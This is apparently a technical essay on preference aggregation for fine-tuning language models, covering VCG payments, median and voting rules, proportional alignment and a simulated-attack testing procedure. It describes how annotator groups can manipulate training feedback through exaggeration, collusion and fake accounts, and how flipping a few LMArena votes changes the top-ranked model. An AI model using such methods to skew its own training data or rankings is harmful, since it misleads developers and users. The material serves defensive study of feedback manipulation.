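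This part of the proof has a gap because it treats every unilateral rule as a dictatorship. Letting a randomly drawn annotator choose from a random half of the responses is also strategyproof. A quarter of the time, that half would exclude the annotator's private favourite and include the compromise, so this rule would reach about a third of the best total. Giving each annotator ten private favourites, all worth slightly more than the compromise, seems to repair the gap, because the drawn annotator would then choose the compromise only about once in 2,000 draws.

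A second difficulty is that Gibbard's theorem for lotteries requires that lying never benefits anyone, whatever utilities underlie their ranking, whereas the construction fixes those utilities in advance. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that nobody has yet fully described the strategyproof rules for lotteries when people maximise expected utility. The 1/k bound is therefore firm for policies that always give the same response, but less certain for lotteries that depend on how strongly people feel.

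Even where the bound holds, it is a poor guide to the typical loss. With two groups it allows a loss of half the total, but in the running example a dictatorship by group 1 selects A, which has the highest total anyway. A dictatorship by group 2 selects C and still reaches 9 of the possible 11. The proof also assumes that people can hold any ranking, but real preferences over replies have more structure. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound by restricting the setting and tolerating small gains from lying.

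The bound also measures welfare as a sum, so it can understate how bad the outcome is for a designer who cares about the worst-off annotator. In the table, the worst-off annotator gets 0 from P and 0.99 from Q, so if welfare is measured by the minimum, the dictatorship that chooses P achieves none of the welfare Q would have given.

### Charging groups for their influence

If participants can pay money, a designer can maximise the sum of utilities without rewarding lies. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule does this by charging each participant for the loss their presence causes everyone else. Utilities must then be measured in money, so a group's utility for a reply is the most it would pay for that reply.

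In the running example, with the two groups weighted equally, A has the highest sum. Without group 1, group 2 would get C, which it values at 4.5, instead of A, which it values at 1. Group 1 therefore pays the difference, 3.5. Group 2 pays nothing, because group 1 would get A even without group 2. The table shows what each group would pay for each outcome if the other reports honestly.

| Response | Group 1 pays | Group 1 is left with | Group 2 pays | Group 2 is left with |
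|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 4.5 | 5.5 | −1 |

Group 2 can still force C by exaggerating, but it would then owe the 5.5 that group 1 loses and would end with −1 instead of 1. Forcing B would leave it with 0. Both groups do best under A, the outcome that honest reports produce.

This works in general because, after the payment, participant i is left with

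uᵢ(x) + (the others' reported total for x) − (the others' best reported total without i)

where x is the response that wins. Nothing that i reports can change the last term. The first two terms add up to the total that the designer maximises, but with i's true utility in place of the reported one. Participant i therefore wants the designer to maximise the true total, and an honest report makes the designer do so.

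The method also works with a KL penalty, as long as the designer subtracts the penalty from the others' total. Sun and colleagues develop this version for fine-tuning. In the earlier case with β = 1, group 2 lowers its rating for A from 1 to 0. The lie still raises the policy's utility to group 2 from 2.05 to 2.81, but the group's payment rises from 0.66 to 1.55, so lying leaves it with 1.26 instead of 1.39.

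Group 2 would again have an incentive to lie if it received group 1's payment of 3.5, even though compensating it for losing out would seem fair. It could rate C at 6.4 instead of 4.5. A would still win, 11 to 10.9, but group 2 would receive 5.4. The simplest solution is for the developer to keep the money, but it would then earn more when its users disagree more.

### Which welfare rules payments can support

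VCG payments remove the incentive to misreport when the designer maximizes the sum of utilities, but no payments can do the same for maximin or Nash welfare. Suppose a designer uses maximin and group 1's utilities for A, B and C are 10, 6 and 4.5. C wins if group 1 reports truthfully, but group 1 could get B by misreporting. To remove that incentive, the designer must charge group 1 at least 1.5 more for B than for C.

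Suppose instead that group 1's utilities are 6, 2 and 1. The minimums are 1 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, so B wins. Group 1 values B only 1 more than C, so it will report truthfully only if B's price is at most 1 more than C's. The prices can depend on what group 2 reports, but not on which of these preferences group 1 really has, so the same prices must meet both conditions, which is impossible.

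The product rule fails in a similar way. With the usual utilities B wins, so B can cost group 1 at most 1.5 more than C. If group 1's utilities for A, B and C were instead 20, 16.2 and 14.5, the products would be 20, 64.8 and 65.25, so C would win and B would have to cost at least 1.7 more than C. No payments can meet both conditions. Allowing lotteries doesn't fix either rule in these examples.

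The economist Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 how general this is. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, give the exact statement. Suppose there are at least three options, each of which can win, and each participant may value each option at any amount. If some system of payments makes a rule truthful, the rule must pick the option a that maximises

λ₁u₁(a) + … + λₙuₙ(a) − κ(a)

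where each λ is a fixed weight for a participant and κ(a) is a fixed handicap for the option. The theorem is the counterpart of Gibbard–Satterthwaite for settings with money. A dictatorship is still possible, with all the weight on one participant, but so is any other weighted sum.

The theorem can fail if utilities have limits. Mishra and Sen describe a truthful rule for two participants and three options, with utilities between 0 and 1, that isn't a weighted sum. But they also prove that, within such limits, any truthful rule that treats all options alike must still be a weighted sum, with no handicaps. This rules out maximin and Nash welfare, which both treat all options alike, even though Nash welfare already limits utilities to positive values.

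A designer who wants to protect group 2 can still give it more weight in advance. If group 2 counts double, B wins with a weighted sum of 14, against 12 for A and 13.5 for C. With payments adjusted for the weights, group 1 pays 1, group 2 pays 2, and both do best by being honest. But if the designer recalculated the weights from the reports to match maximin or the product, as the training methods for those rules do, groups would gain by lying about the utilities that determine the weights.

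### Payments in fine-tuning

In 2024, Sun and colleagues proposed a payment scheme for an organisation that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals of a city. In their experiment with Llama-2 7B, a group that paid nothing gained by overstating its size or distorting its preferences. When the group had to pay, reporting honestly left it best off in every setting tested.

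Further tests used three groups, which mainly wanted helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The table shows the results for group 1, whose value from the model is its size multiplied by an average score between 0 and 1.

| Group sizes | Group 1's report | Value to group 1 | Left after payment | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | Honest | 2.66 | 0.57 | 3.08 |
| 3, 2, 1 | Size overstated by half | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
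| 4, 5, 3 | Honest | 1.05 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Size doubled | 3.54 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 3, 1, 4 | Honest | 0.79 | 0.79 | 5.37 |
| 3, 1, 4 | Preferences distorted | 2.66 | −1.04 | 3.54 |

Without payments, the lie more than tripled what group 1 got from the model in two of the three cases and reduced the total for all groups by about a third. With payments, it left group 1 with a loss. The payments were certain to work because the researchers selected each model from a fixed list using exact scores, and VCG is provably truthful under those conditions. The results without payments are more informative because they show how much a group could gain by lying and how much damage it could do.

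To calculate exact payments, the developer has to measure how much each group's presence reduces the others' welfare. This means training another model without that group, so ten groups need ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can use the checkpoints saved during the main run, which needs no extra training but doesn't strictly guarantee honest reporting, because the checkpoints depend on the reports. Or it can train the extra models only briefly, which keeps the guarantee but may mean paying some groups instead of charging them.

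For the sum with a KL penalty, Sun and colleagues prove that any other truthful payment rule can differ from theirs only by an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect. If the developer never pays the groups, no truthful scheme can charge less than theirs. They also show that if errors in the reward models leave every estimated score within ε of the score the group reported, a group of size w can gain at most 2wε by lying about its preferences.

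In these results, each group reports a reward model. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the payments from pairwise comparisons. Its method asks each participant K questions, chosen to be as informative as possible, fits a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers, and applies VCG to the estimates. With high probability, the gain from any misreport stays below a bound that shrinks as 1/√K, so halving the bound takes four times as many questions. The possible loss to an honest participant shrinks at the same rate.

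The method assumes that the designer knows how noisy each person's answers are, which is the comparability problem again. The designer can measure this noise by attaching different sums of money to the options. The answers then show how much money it takes to change each person's choice, which puts everyone's utilities in the same unit. Landolt and colleagues tested their method in a numerical case study of households that shift their electricity use. They rely on comparisons because households would find it hard to state their exact costs in money, and people would probably find it even harder to put a price on a reply about grief.

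Other schemes pay annotators for good answers instead of charging groups for influence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* covers both VCG-style fine-tuning and an older method, peer prediction, which bases each person's pay on how their answer relates to other people's. The simplest version pays two people when they agree, which would reward lying here. A member of group 2 comparing A with C would match a randomly chosen annotator 40% of the time by answering honestly and 60% of the time by lying. Bayesian truth serum avoids this by paying for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. But even that gives annotators no reason to be honest if they care more about the policy than the fee.

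*Users as Annotators* (2025) tries to identify high-quality feedback without using payments. It generates two replies to a prompt, one from a model known to be weaker than the other, and gives less weight to users who often prefer the weaker model's reply. This should catch careless users, but it would not catch a group that exaggerates only on questions about religion. It could also penalise users who prefer the weaker model because its values are closer to their own.

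### Objections to payments

When utilities are measured in money, a wealthier group has more influence. Suppose group 2 is richer than group 1 and would pay twice the amount in the table for each reply. The sums become 12 for A, 14 for B and 13.5 for C, so B wins, although neither group feels differently about the replies.

Limited budgets also break the guarantee of honesty. If group 2 can't pay more than 3, the developer might cap its bill there. Forcing C would then cost group 2 only 3 and leave it with 1.5, more than the 1 it gets by reporting honestly.

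Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, show that this problem extends beyond one kind of cap. VCG assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a participant no matter how much they are already paying. A somewhat weaker condition is enough, namely that the extra amount a person would pay to get A instead of B does not depend on the price of B. Tight budgets, risk aversion and changes in wealth can all violate this condition.

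Ma and colleagues prove that if participants may have any of the ordinary preferences that VCG assumes, or a single other one that violates this condition, then every reasonable truthful rule is a dictatorship with fixed prices. One participant picks a response from a price list that the others can't affect. A reasonable rule picks a single option, lets every option win in some case, never pays participants, and never leaves an honest one worse off than if they got their least favourite option for free. So payments get around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem only if money has much the same meaning for everyone at every price. The designer could give each group an equal budget of points instead of using money, but points are worth nothing outside the scheme, so people have no reason to save them. Ma and colleagues list points among the cases that the standard assumption doesn't fit.

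Collusion is a more immediate threat, since the VCG guarantee covers only participants who act alone. In a mild case, group 2 claims to be indifferent between all three replies. A still wins, but group 1 now pays nothing. The two groups can share the 3.5 saved, and only the developer is worse off.

The problem is worse when allies want the same reply. Suppose group 2 registers as two organisations, and each rates C at 20 and the other replies at 0. C wins, and it would still win if either organisation withdrew, so neither pays anything. As a single group, they would have paid 5.5 for the same result. Payments therefore make it more important to know who the participants are.

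Even if none of this happened, a developer would have to justify selling influence over a model that other people use. The best defence is that under VCG, groups pay only for the harm they cause to others, whereas without payments the group that exaggerates most gets its influence for free. The strength of this defence depends on the annotators' role. On the authority model that Coyne describes, they act as a small legislature for the people affected, and few people would accept a legislature whose decisions depended on what each side could pay. If annotators only supply evidence, it is reasonable to pay them for accuracy, but VCG charges for influence and doesn't reward accuracy.

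Kleine Buening and colleagues reject payments, arguing that they are often impractical. That seems right for a public chatbot, where religious users would have to outbid secular ones before the model offered religious comfort to a grieving person. The objection is less convincing for departments of one company, which already share the model's cost and can settle the payments within a common budget.

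## Rules that reduce the gain from misreporting

Even without payments, a designer can make lying less rewarding by ignoring the part of a report that liars distort, such as how strongly a group claims to feel. Honest people then can't convey that information either, so these designs usually reduce welfare somewhat.

### Taking the median of reward weights

Suppose each annotator's utility for a reply is a weighted sum of its features, and five annotators give religious language weights of −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The mean and the median are both 0.3, so a designer who uses either will include religious language. If the first annotator reports −9 instead of −0.2, the mean drops to −1.46, and a designer who uses the mean will remove religious language. The median stays at 0.3 because that annotator was already below it, so no lower report can move it.

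Kleine Buening and colleagues turn this into a training method, which they call the pessimistic median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). The designer follows four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of Bradley–Terry weights to each annotator's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, construct a confidence set of all the weights that are plausible given those comparisons.
3. Pick one plausible set of weights per annotator and take the median on every feature. Doing this for every combination of picks gives a collection of plausible medians.
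4. Value each policy by the plausible median that is least favourable to it, and choose the policy with the highest value.

With probability at least 1 − δ, annotator i's gain from any misreport is at most

c · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of comparisons from each annotator, d the number of features, k the number of annotators and c a constant. Halving the possible gain therefore takes about four times as many comparisons from each person. The factor κᵢ measures how poorly annotator i's comparisons cover the policies that training might produce. Guarantees about welfare usually require good data only on the best policy. This one requires good data on all of them, because a lie could steer training anywhere. Annotators can't change κᵢ themselves, since it depends on which replies they compared and not on their answers.

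If the designer knew every reported weight exactly, annotators would always do best by reporting honestly, but estimation error lets them gain from misreporting. An annotator with a true weight of 0.05 may appear to have a negative weight after a few noisy choices, and can prevent this by choosing as decisively as someone with a weight of 5. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that such exaggeration does little harm, since it keeps the sign of the weight correct and does not change their bound on the loss of welfare.

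The first part of that bound comes from estimation error and is a multiple of k · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n), adjusted for how well the data cover the best policy. Because of the factor k, doubling the number of annotators requires roughly four times as many comparisons from each to keep this part from growing. The second part comes from using the median instead of the mean and is a multiple of √(d · log(k/δ) / k), which shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

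The claim that this further loss shrinks seems too optimistic. The proof relies on the median approaching the mean in a large sample, which happens when preferences are spread symmetrically but not when they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of annotators have a weight of −0.1 on a feature and 40%, perhaps the poorer students who needed to hear about Pell Grants, have a weight of 1. However many people the designer recruits, the median is −0.1 and the mean is 0.34, so the method removes a feature that would have raised average welfare.

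The running example has the same problem. With 60 annotators from group 1 and 40 from group 2, the median on every feature is group 1's weight, so the policy is A and group 2 gets a utility of 1. Group 2 can't change this by lying, but the policy would still be A even if A were disastrous for group 2. Treating each group as a single annotator doesn't help, because the median of two numbers is usually taken to be their mean, which either group can shift by misreporting.

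### Why the features must be independent

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the 1/k limit on the welfare of strategyproof methods by assuming that the designer can set each feature independently of the others. Training then pushes a feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive, and as low as possible if it is negative. Since only the median's sign affects the result, an annotator who wants a feature raised can do no better than report their true, positive weight.

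The guarantee can fail when features compete. Suppose a short reply has room for practical advice or religious comfort, but not both.

| | Weight on practical advice | Weight on religious comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Annotator 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Annotator 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Median | 3 | 3.5 |

With honest reports, religious comfort wins with a median weight of 3.5, against 3 for practical advice. If annotator 1 claims a weight of 4 on practical advice, its median rises to 4 and it wins, which gives annotator 1 a utility of 3 instead of 2. If the reply had room for both features, it would include both, and annotator 1 would have no reason to lie.

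Real replies have many such conflicts. A reply can't be both brief and thorough, and the reply to the grieving user can't be both purely secular and religious. Independence is more plausible across many prompts than within one reply, since a model can be brief on some topics and thorough on others. The paper is theoretical, so it gives no evidence on how much annotators could gain when the assumption is only roughly true. Under a matching assumption, the same guarantees hold for tasks with several steps, such as long conversations.

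### Impact space

Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe preferences as weights on features, but in their setting a model chooses between two candidate replies. Each prompt with its two candidates is a query. Write q for the difference between the features of the two replies, and P for the probability that the model picks the first. The model's impact is

ψ = average of q · (P − ½)

over the queries that users will bring. If we multiply a person's weights by the impact, feature by feature, and add up the results, we get that person's gain over a model that tosses a coin on every query. The impact therefore contains everything a designer needs to know about a model's effect on welfare.

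For the running example, we can use the two groups' utilities as the two features, so the impact is each group's gain over a coin toss. If every pair of responses comes up equally often, a coin toss gives the groups average utilities of 6.83 and 3.17. A model that always follows group 1's ranking has an impact of (1.83, −1.17). Group 2's ranking is the reverse, so a model that always follows it has an impact of (−1.83, 1.17).

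The possible impacts form a convex set, so any average of two of them is also possible. Each impact in the interior of the set corresponds to exactly one setting of the model's weights, if we ignore weight changes that affect no query. A designer can therefore first decide how much each group should gain and then find the model that produces those gains.

### Voting query by query

Under the sum rule, group 2 got C chosen by rating A at 0, B at 4 and C at 10. A designer can make this lie useless by recording only which response each person prefers on each query, as a vote of +1 or −1. Group 2's exaggerated ratings rank the responses in the same order as its true utilities, so they produce the same votes.

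Wojtowicz and colleagues allow any formula for combining the votes on a query, provided that an extra vote for a reply never lowers its probability and that a unanimous vote always wins. They prove that all such rules are strategyproof. A person's gain is a sum over queries, and on each query they control only their own vote. An honest vote makes each term as large as that person can, so honest votes also maximise the total. If group 2 falsely ranks B first, as it did under Borda, only its vote between B and C changes, and that vote now goes against its true preference.

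The designer could decide each query by simple majority or require a two-thirds vote to overturn a default. If group 1 has 60% of the votes and group 2 has 40%, simple majority selects group 1's preferred reply on every query. Group 1 then gets 8.67 and group 2 gets 2, however much group 2 has at stake. If the designer instead makes each reply's probability equal to its share of the votes, group 1 gets 7.2 and group 2 gets 2.93.

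These proofs assume that the designer knows each person's reported weights. In practice, annotators judge only some of the queries, and the designer has to infer their votes on the rest from noisy choices. An annotator could still gain by answering as if a weak preference were strong, so that the designer doesn't misread it.

### How close pooled training comes

If a model trained on pooled comparisons picks between drafts with the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities, it works like letting a randomly drawn annotator choose. When annotators choose without noise, each draft's chance of being picked equals its share of the votes. The training queries must represent the queries users bring. If some people label more of the queries on one topic, their votes count for more on that topic, but nobody gains by lying.

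With noisy choices, an annotator who feels strongly contributes a more lopsided vote, so exaggeration works again. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that anyone can gain by choosing as if their preferences were stronger than they are, and that exaggerating more always gains them more. But the total gain can be small. In the running example at 60:40, honest noisy choices give group 2 a utility of 2.91, and exaggeration cannot raise it above 2.97. This maximum gain shrinks exponentially as people's choices become more decisive.

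This protection disappears when training uses a large β, as in the earlier example where group 2 gained by ranking B first.

### One model in place of a random dictator

The random dictatorship described earlier draws a person at random and lets them choose from all the responses. In the running example, if each group is equally likely to be drawn, the result is an even lottery between A and C, with utilities of 7.25 and 2.75. The rule is strategyproof, but it never selects B.

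Kim and colleagues show that a designer can't run this version from pairwise comparisons alone. Consider two populations:

- In one, a third of people rank X over Y over Z, a third rank Y over X over Z, and a third rank Z over X over Y.
- In the other, two thirds rank X over Y over Z, and a third rank Z over Y over X.

In both populations, X beats Y, X beats Z and Y beats Z by two to one. Yet a random dictator would choose Y a third of the time in one population and never in the other. The designer can't work out these probabilities from the pairwise results and would have to ask people for their favourite.

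The version that Wojtowicz and colleagues study needs only pairwise comparisons, because the dictator chooses between two replies. Its impact is the average of the impacts that each person would choose, weighted by their chance of being drawn. Since the set of possible impacts is convex, this average is itself possible, and a single model can produce it. (If it lies on the edge of the set, as it does when everyone agrees on a query, a model can only come arbitrarily close.)

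At 60:40 in the running example, a random dictator picks A over B, A over C and B over C 60% of the time each. The single model picks A over B 57% of the time, A over C 63% and B over C 57%. These odds differ on every query, but the differences cancel out, and both procedures give the groups 7.2 and 2.93. The guarantee covers only averages over all queries, so the model's odds on a particular query can differ from the random dictator's.

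If the groups are the same size, their votes cancel and the model chooses at random on every query. The rule is still strategyproof, but the feedback has no effect on the policy.

### Tests on four kinds of human choice

To measure the loss from random dictatorship, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted each person's weights to real choices and calculated the best possible policy for the sum. The table shows the share of the possible gain over a coin toss that random dictatorship lost. The margin is the average gap between the share of people who favour the majority's option and the share who favour the other one.

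| Choices | Average margin | Share of the possible gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Language-model replies | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

The kidney data record choices between two patients who differ in features such as years on the waiting list and expected years of life gained. The food data come from 19 people connected to a food-rescue charity, who each made 45 choices about where to send donations. The language-model data are survey choices collected by Zhang and colleagues, limited to 2,387 people who gave at least 20 answers. The trolley problems come from the Moral Machine website.

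Random dictatorship lost more where people were more evenly divided. In the running example, the split is 60:40, a margin of 20 points, and the rule loses 80% of the possible gain. A designer can estimate the margin from existing comparisons before choosing a rule. If most queries have large majorities, requiring strategyproofness sacrifices relatively little. On a question like the reply to the grieving user, it could lose nearly all the gain from feedback.

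In all four datasets, random dictatorship was also fairer when choices were decisive, in that people's outcomes varied less than under the utilitarian rule or pooled training.

The calculations treat everyone's choices as honest, so they measure how much welfare is lost by protecting against misreporting, but not whether anyone would have lied without that protection. They also assume that preferences are weighted sums of a few features, 15 for the language-model replies. Adding squared features raised the accuracy of predictions on those replies from 74.5% to 77.3%, but made the predicted probabilities worse. If the more complex description were correct, a utilitarian policy based on the simpler one would lose about 4% of the attainable welfare, much less than the 26% lost under random dictatorship.

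### Floors against harm

A designer can recover some of this welfare by maximising the sum while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that this minimum could be, for example, what each person would get from a coin toss, a fixed fraction of the best they could have had, or what they would get under random dictatorship.

In the running example, this last floor is 7.25 for group 1 and 2.75 for group 2. The best policy then gives A 42% of the time and B 58%, so group 1 gets a utility of 7.67 and group 2 gets exactly its floor. Group 1 does better than under the lottery between A and C, and group 2 does no worse. The designer can find this policy by maximising a weighted sum in which group 2's weight rises from 1 to 4/3. In general, only people who would otherwise fall below their floor get extra weight.

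But the floors depend on the reports, so the rule is no longer strategyproof. If group 2 claims that B is worth 3.6 to it instead of 4, the designer needs more B to reach the floor and lowers A's share to 33%, which raises group 2's true utility to 3.02. In the language-model data, the loss from the floors came mostly from a small number of people who would otherwise have fallen below them. Everyone else would have been better off without those people, so anyone who can pass as one of them has a lot of influence.

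Another constraint limits how much a liar can harm everyone else, though the liar can still gain. The designer fixes a reference policy, such as the current model, and requires that, for each person, the average welfare of everyone else be no more than a set amount below what it is under that policy. The limit on each person depends only on the other people's reports, so no one can loosen their own limit by lying. The constraint would help in the case where one annotator with an exaggerated weight wiped out the welfare of ten others, provided the reference policy served those ten well.

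Under both constraints, the designer chooses the numbers. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that this concentrates power in whoever sets them, and that their framework does not address who should do so.

### Limiting influence to a group's share

Kim and colleagues accept that groups may lie, but limit what a group can get by lying. They define a group as everyone with the same favourite response and propose two conditions.

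Population-proportional alignment requires that each group's favourite be chosen with a probability of at least α times the group's share of the population, where α is above zero and may depend on people's preferences. With α = 1, a group making up 40% of the population would see its favourite at least 40% of the time.

Population-bounded manipulability requires that a group with share w can't push its favourite above a probability of

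γ₁ · w + γ₂

by misreporting, where γ₁ is positive and the two coefficients add up to 1. With coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2, a tenth of users could push their favourite to at most 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 28%. Only a group that includes everyone could make its favourite certain. RLHF without a KL penalty and Nash learning both fail the two conditions for every choice of α and of the coefficients.

The algorithm needs no group labels. For each response, it computes u, the lowest share of votes that the response gets against any other response. People who rank a response first choose it in every comparison, so their share of the population can't exceed u. The policy then picks each response with probability proportional to its u.

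In the running example at 60:40, with noise-free choices, u is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for both B and C. The policy gives A 43% of the time and B and C 29% each, for utilities of 7.29 and 2.86. B gets as much probability as C, although it is nobody's favourite, because the pairwise data are consistent with it being somebody's. The probability of each group's favourite is about 71% of that group's share of users.

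For this algorithm, Kim and colleagues prove coefficients of ½ and ½, a much weaker guarantee than 0.8 and 0.2. A tenth of users could push their favourite to at most 55%. They also prove a tighter limit of u / (u + 1 − w), where w is the group's share of users and u depends on how popular its favourite is with everyone else. If the favourite's lowest vote share against any other response is exactly half, u is 0.5 and the limit for a tenth of users is 36%.

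Group 1 can reach its limit in the running example by falsely ranking B last. This lowers B's u to zero and raises A's probability from 43% to 60%, the group's share of the population. Group 1's utility rises from 7.29 to 7.8. Group 2 can use a similar lie to raise C's probability from 29% to 40%, but its utility falls from 2.86 to 2.4 because B no longer appears and A appears more often. The condition has a weakness because it measures success only by how often a group's favourite appears. A group may care more about avoiding its worst response, and the formula doesn't limit what it could gain that way.

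A designer who wants to follow the majority more closely can multiply each u by exp(βu) before computing the probabilities. (This β is unrelated to the one that controls how strongly training optimises the policy.) A higher β favours the responses with the highest u, and as β goes to infinity, the policy always gives a response that beats every other by a majority, if one exists. The designer then loses the guarantee of proportionality, and no rule can guarantee both proportionality and the choice of such a majority winner.

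### Experiments with the share-based rule

In the film experiment described earlier, the share-based rule with β = 1 cut the average gain from manipulation to 0.09 percentage points, compared with 6.1 under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning.

Kim and colleagues found that their rule made the policy more proportional but less popular. They measured how often people would prefer a film drawn from each policy to one picked at random. The figure was 78% for RLHF, 77% for Nash learning and 60% for the most proportional version of their rule. That version showed every group its favourite at least 49% as often as the group's size would warrant, while RLHF and Nash learning never showed some groups their favourite.

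They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, and compared it with a model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO). One task asked for a favourite colour, with 1,000 simulated people and ten possible answers. Two other tasks used 52,000 ordinary prompts and two simulated groups, split 80:20. The groups wanted different levels of expertise in one task and different tones in the other. To calculate proportionality, they divided how often each group's favourite appeared by the group's size and took the lowest result. They measured the win rate against the untrained model.

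| Task | Win rate, share-based rule | Win rate, DPO | Proportionality, share-based rule | Proportionality, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6% | 85.7% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 77.0% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Tone | 84.0% | 84.8% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The rows for expertise and tone are disappointing because, with only two candidate replies, the algorithm should match the groups' sizes exactly and reach a ratio of 1. Either the measurement or the training fell well short of the theory. Kim and colleagues note that using GPT-4.1 to classify which group each reply suited added noise. They measured manipulation only in the film task, so the language-model experiments don't show whether the rule makes lying less rewarding.

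### What a coalition can still do

The guarantees for the median and for voting by query cover one person who misreports alone. They also hold for a group whose members all want exactly the same thing. On each query or independent feature, each member's honest vote already supports what the group wants, so the members gain nothing by coordinating.

People with different preferences can gain by trading votes. Suppose three groups of equal size face two questions about how a model should behave. The table shows what each group gains if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, every group gains zero.

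| | Mention faith to grieving users | Suggest vegetarian recipes by default |
|---|---|---|
| Group X | 3 | −1 |
| Group Y | −1 | 3 |
| Group Z | −4 | −4 |

With honest reports, both proposals fail by two to one under either majority vote or the median. If X and Y agree to support each other's proposal, both pass, X and Y each gain 2, and Z loses 8. X and Y can also gain from this trade under random dictatorship, but it only raises each proposal's chance of passing from 1/3 to 2/3, so Z's expected utility falls by 2.67 instead of 8.

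Strategyproofness does make such deals fragile. Once Y has voted for X's proposal, X gets 3 instead of 2 by breaking its promise and voting against Y's. Y can't easily check how X voted, because feedback is usually private. An organiser who controls the accounts on both sides doesn't have this problem, and neither do groups that expect to trade again and can see from the model's behaviour who kept their word.

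Creating extra accounts also gets around the guarantees. In the example with five annotators, four new accounts with negative weights would be enough to make the median negative. Under random dictatorship, each new account brings only a proportional increase in influence.

The ceiling that Kim and colleagues prove holds even if everyone with the same favourite lies together, and even if all such groups lie at once, as long as each is trying to promote its own favourite. It doesn't cover deals between groups with different favourites. If 10% of users favour a reply and another 60% rank it first in return for help on a different prompt, the reply's probability can reach 70%, above the 55% ceiling for a group of 10%.

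## Testing a chosen rule against organised groups

A proven limit on manipulation holds only under the assumptions of its proof, so a developer should test the chosen rule by simulating attacks on it with the developer's own data before relying on it. Most of this testing requires no language-model training. The developer treats the fitted utilities as true, fixes a sample of prompts and responses, lets simulated groups change their reports, and recalculates the best policy under the rule each time. It can then repeat the worst cases with a small trained model, because training may increase or reduce the effect of false reports.

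| Step | What the developer does | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lets one group at a time search for its best misreport | The gain is large, or keeps growing as the search gets longer |
| 2 | Records the liar's gain and every other group's loss | The group that the rule was meant to protect loses heavily |
| 3 | Repeats the search with coalitions, split groups and invented groups | A few extra accounts change the policy |
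| 4 | Varies the zero, the scale and the group boundaries within what the data allow | Equally plausible settings change who can gain, or by how much |
| 5 | Runs the same attacks on pooled training | The protected group does worse under the new rule than under pooled training |
| 6 | Compares the results with thresholds set in advance | The rule passes only if someone relaxes a threshold |
| 7 | Monitors feedback after release | Linked accounts shift suddenly while other people's views stay the same |

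### Running the test

The other results are only as reliable as the search in step 1. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes several ways to strengthen it, such as starting from many different misreports and running each attempt for longer. Known lies, such as rating everything except the favourite at zero, are good starting points. A better lie may still exist, and researchers can prove otherwise only for restricted kinds of rule. The search should also use only feedback that real people could give. If annotators only compare pairs, simulated liars should change which option they pick in each pair, not submit arbitrary ratings.

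For step 2, the table below shows the most profitable lie under each rule in the running example, when the designer must pick one response.

| Rule | Liar's gain | Other group's loss | Change in the rule's own measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.5 | 5.5 | 11 to 9 |
| Product | 4 | 3 | 24 to 10 |
| Minimum | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 to 1 |

The last column matters because the lies against the product and minimum rules raise total utility. A developer who looked only at the total would miss that the lie against the minimum rule removes more than three quarters of what that rule was chosen to secure.

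In step 3, a coalition's search should maximise the gain of the member who gains least, since that finds deals every member would accept. For invented members, the developer should measure how many accounts are needed to change the model's choice. Suppose group 1 has 60 people, group 2 has 40, and everyone reports honestly. If the product counts persons equally, group 1 needs 49 extra accounts to move its choice from B to A. Under the minimum, one account is enough if the developer lists it as a separate group. The developer should also add near-copies of responses, because a paraphrase can change the winner under Borda.

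Step 4 can change which group looks dangerous. With the original utilities, group 1 has the most to gain from lying under the product. If 20 is added to every utility, the product selects A. Group 2 can then get B by lowering its rating for A by a quarter of a point, gaining 3 in true utility. A developer who tests only one zero point could therefore guard against the wrong group.

Step 4 should also check how much the result depends on a handful of comparisons. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, developed a fast way to do this for Bradley–Terry scores. They use the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate how far each comparison moves the scores. They then change the most influential comparisons and refit the model to check the estimates. They applied this method to votes from LMArena (formerly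 Chatbot Arena), a public leaderboard where visitors compare replies from two anonymous language models. Reversing three of 57,477 votes, or deleting five, changed the top-ranked model. Random changes barely affected the ranking as a whole, so the check needs a targeted search, not just random noise added to the data.

These numbers are so small partly because of near-ties. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the new leader to be ahead by more than the margin of error, they needed 13 times as many changes on average. A change of winner is therefore less informative than the change in each group's utility. Better data also make the winner harder to change. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes a related study by researchers at MIT and IBM, in which deleting two votes changed the winner on LMArena, but changing it on MT-bench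 required deleting 2.74% of the votes. The researchers attribute the difference to MT-bench's carefully constructed questions and expert annotators.

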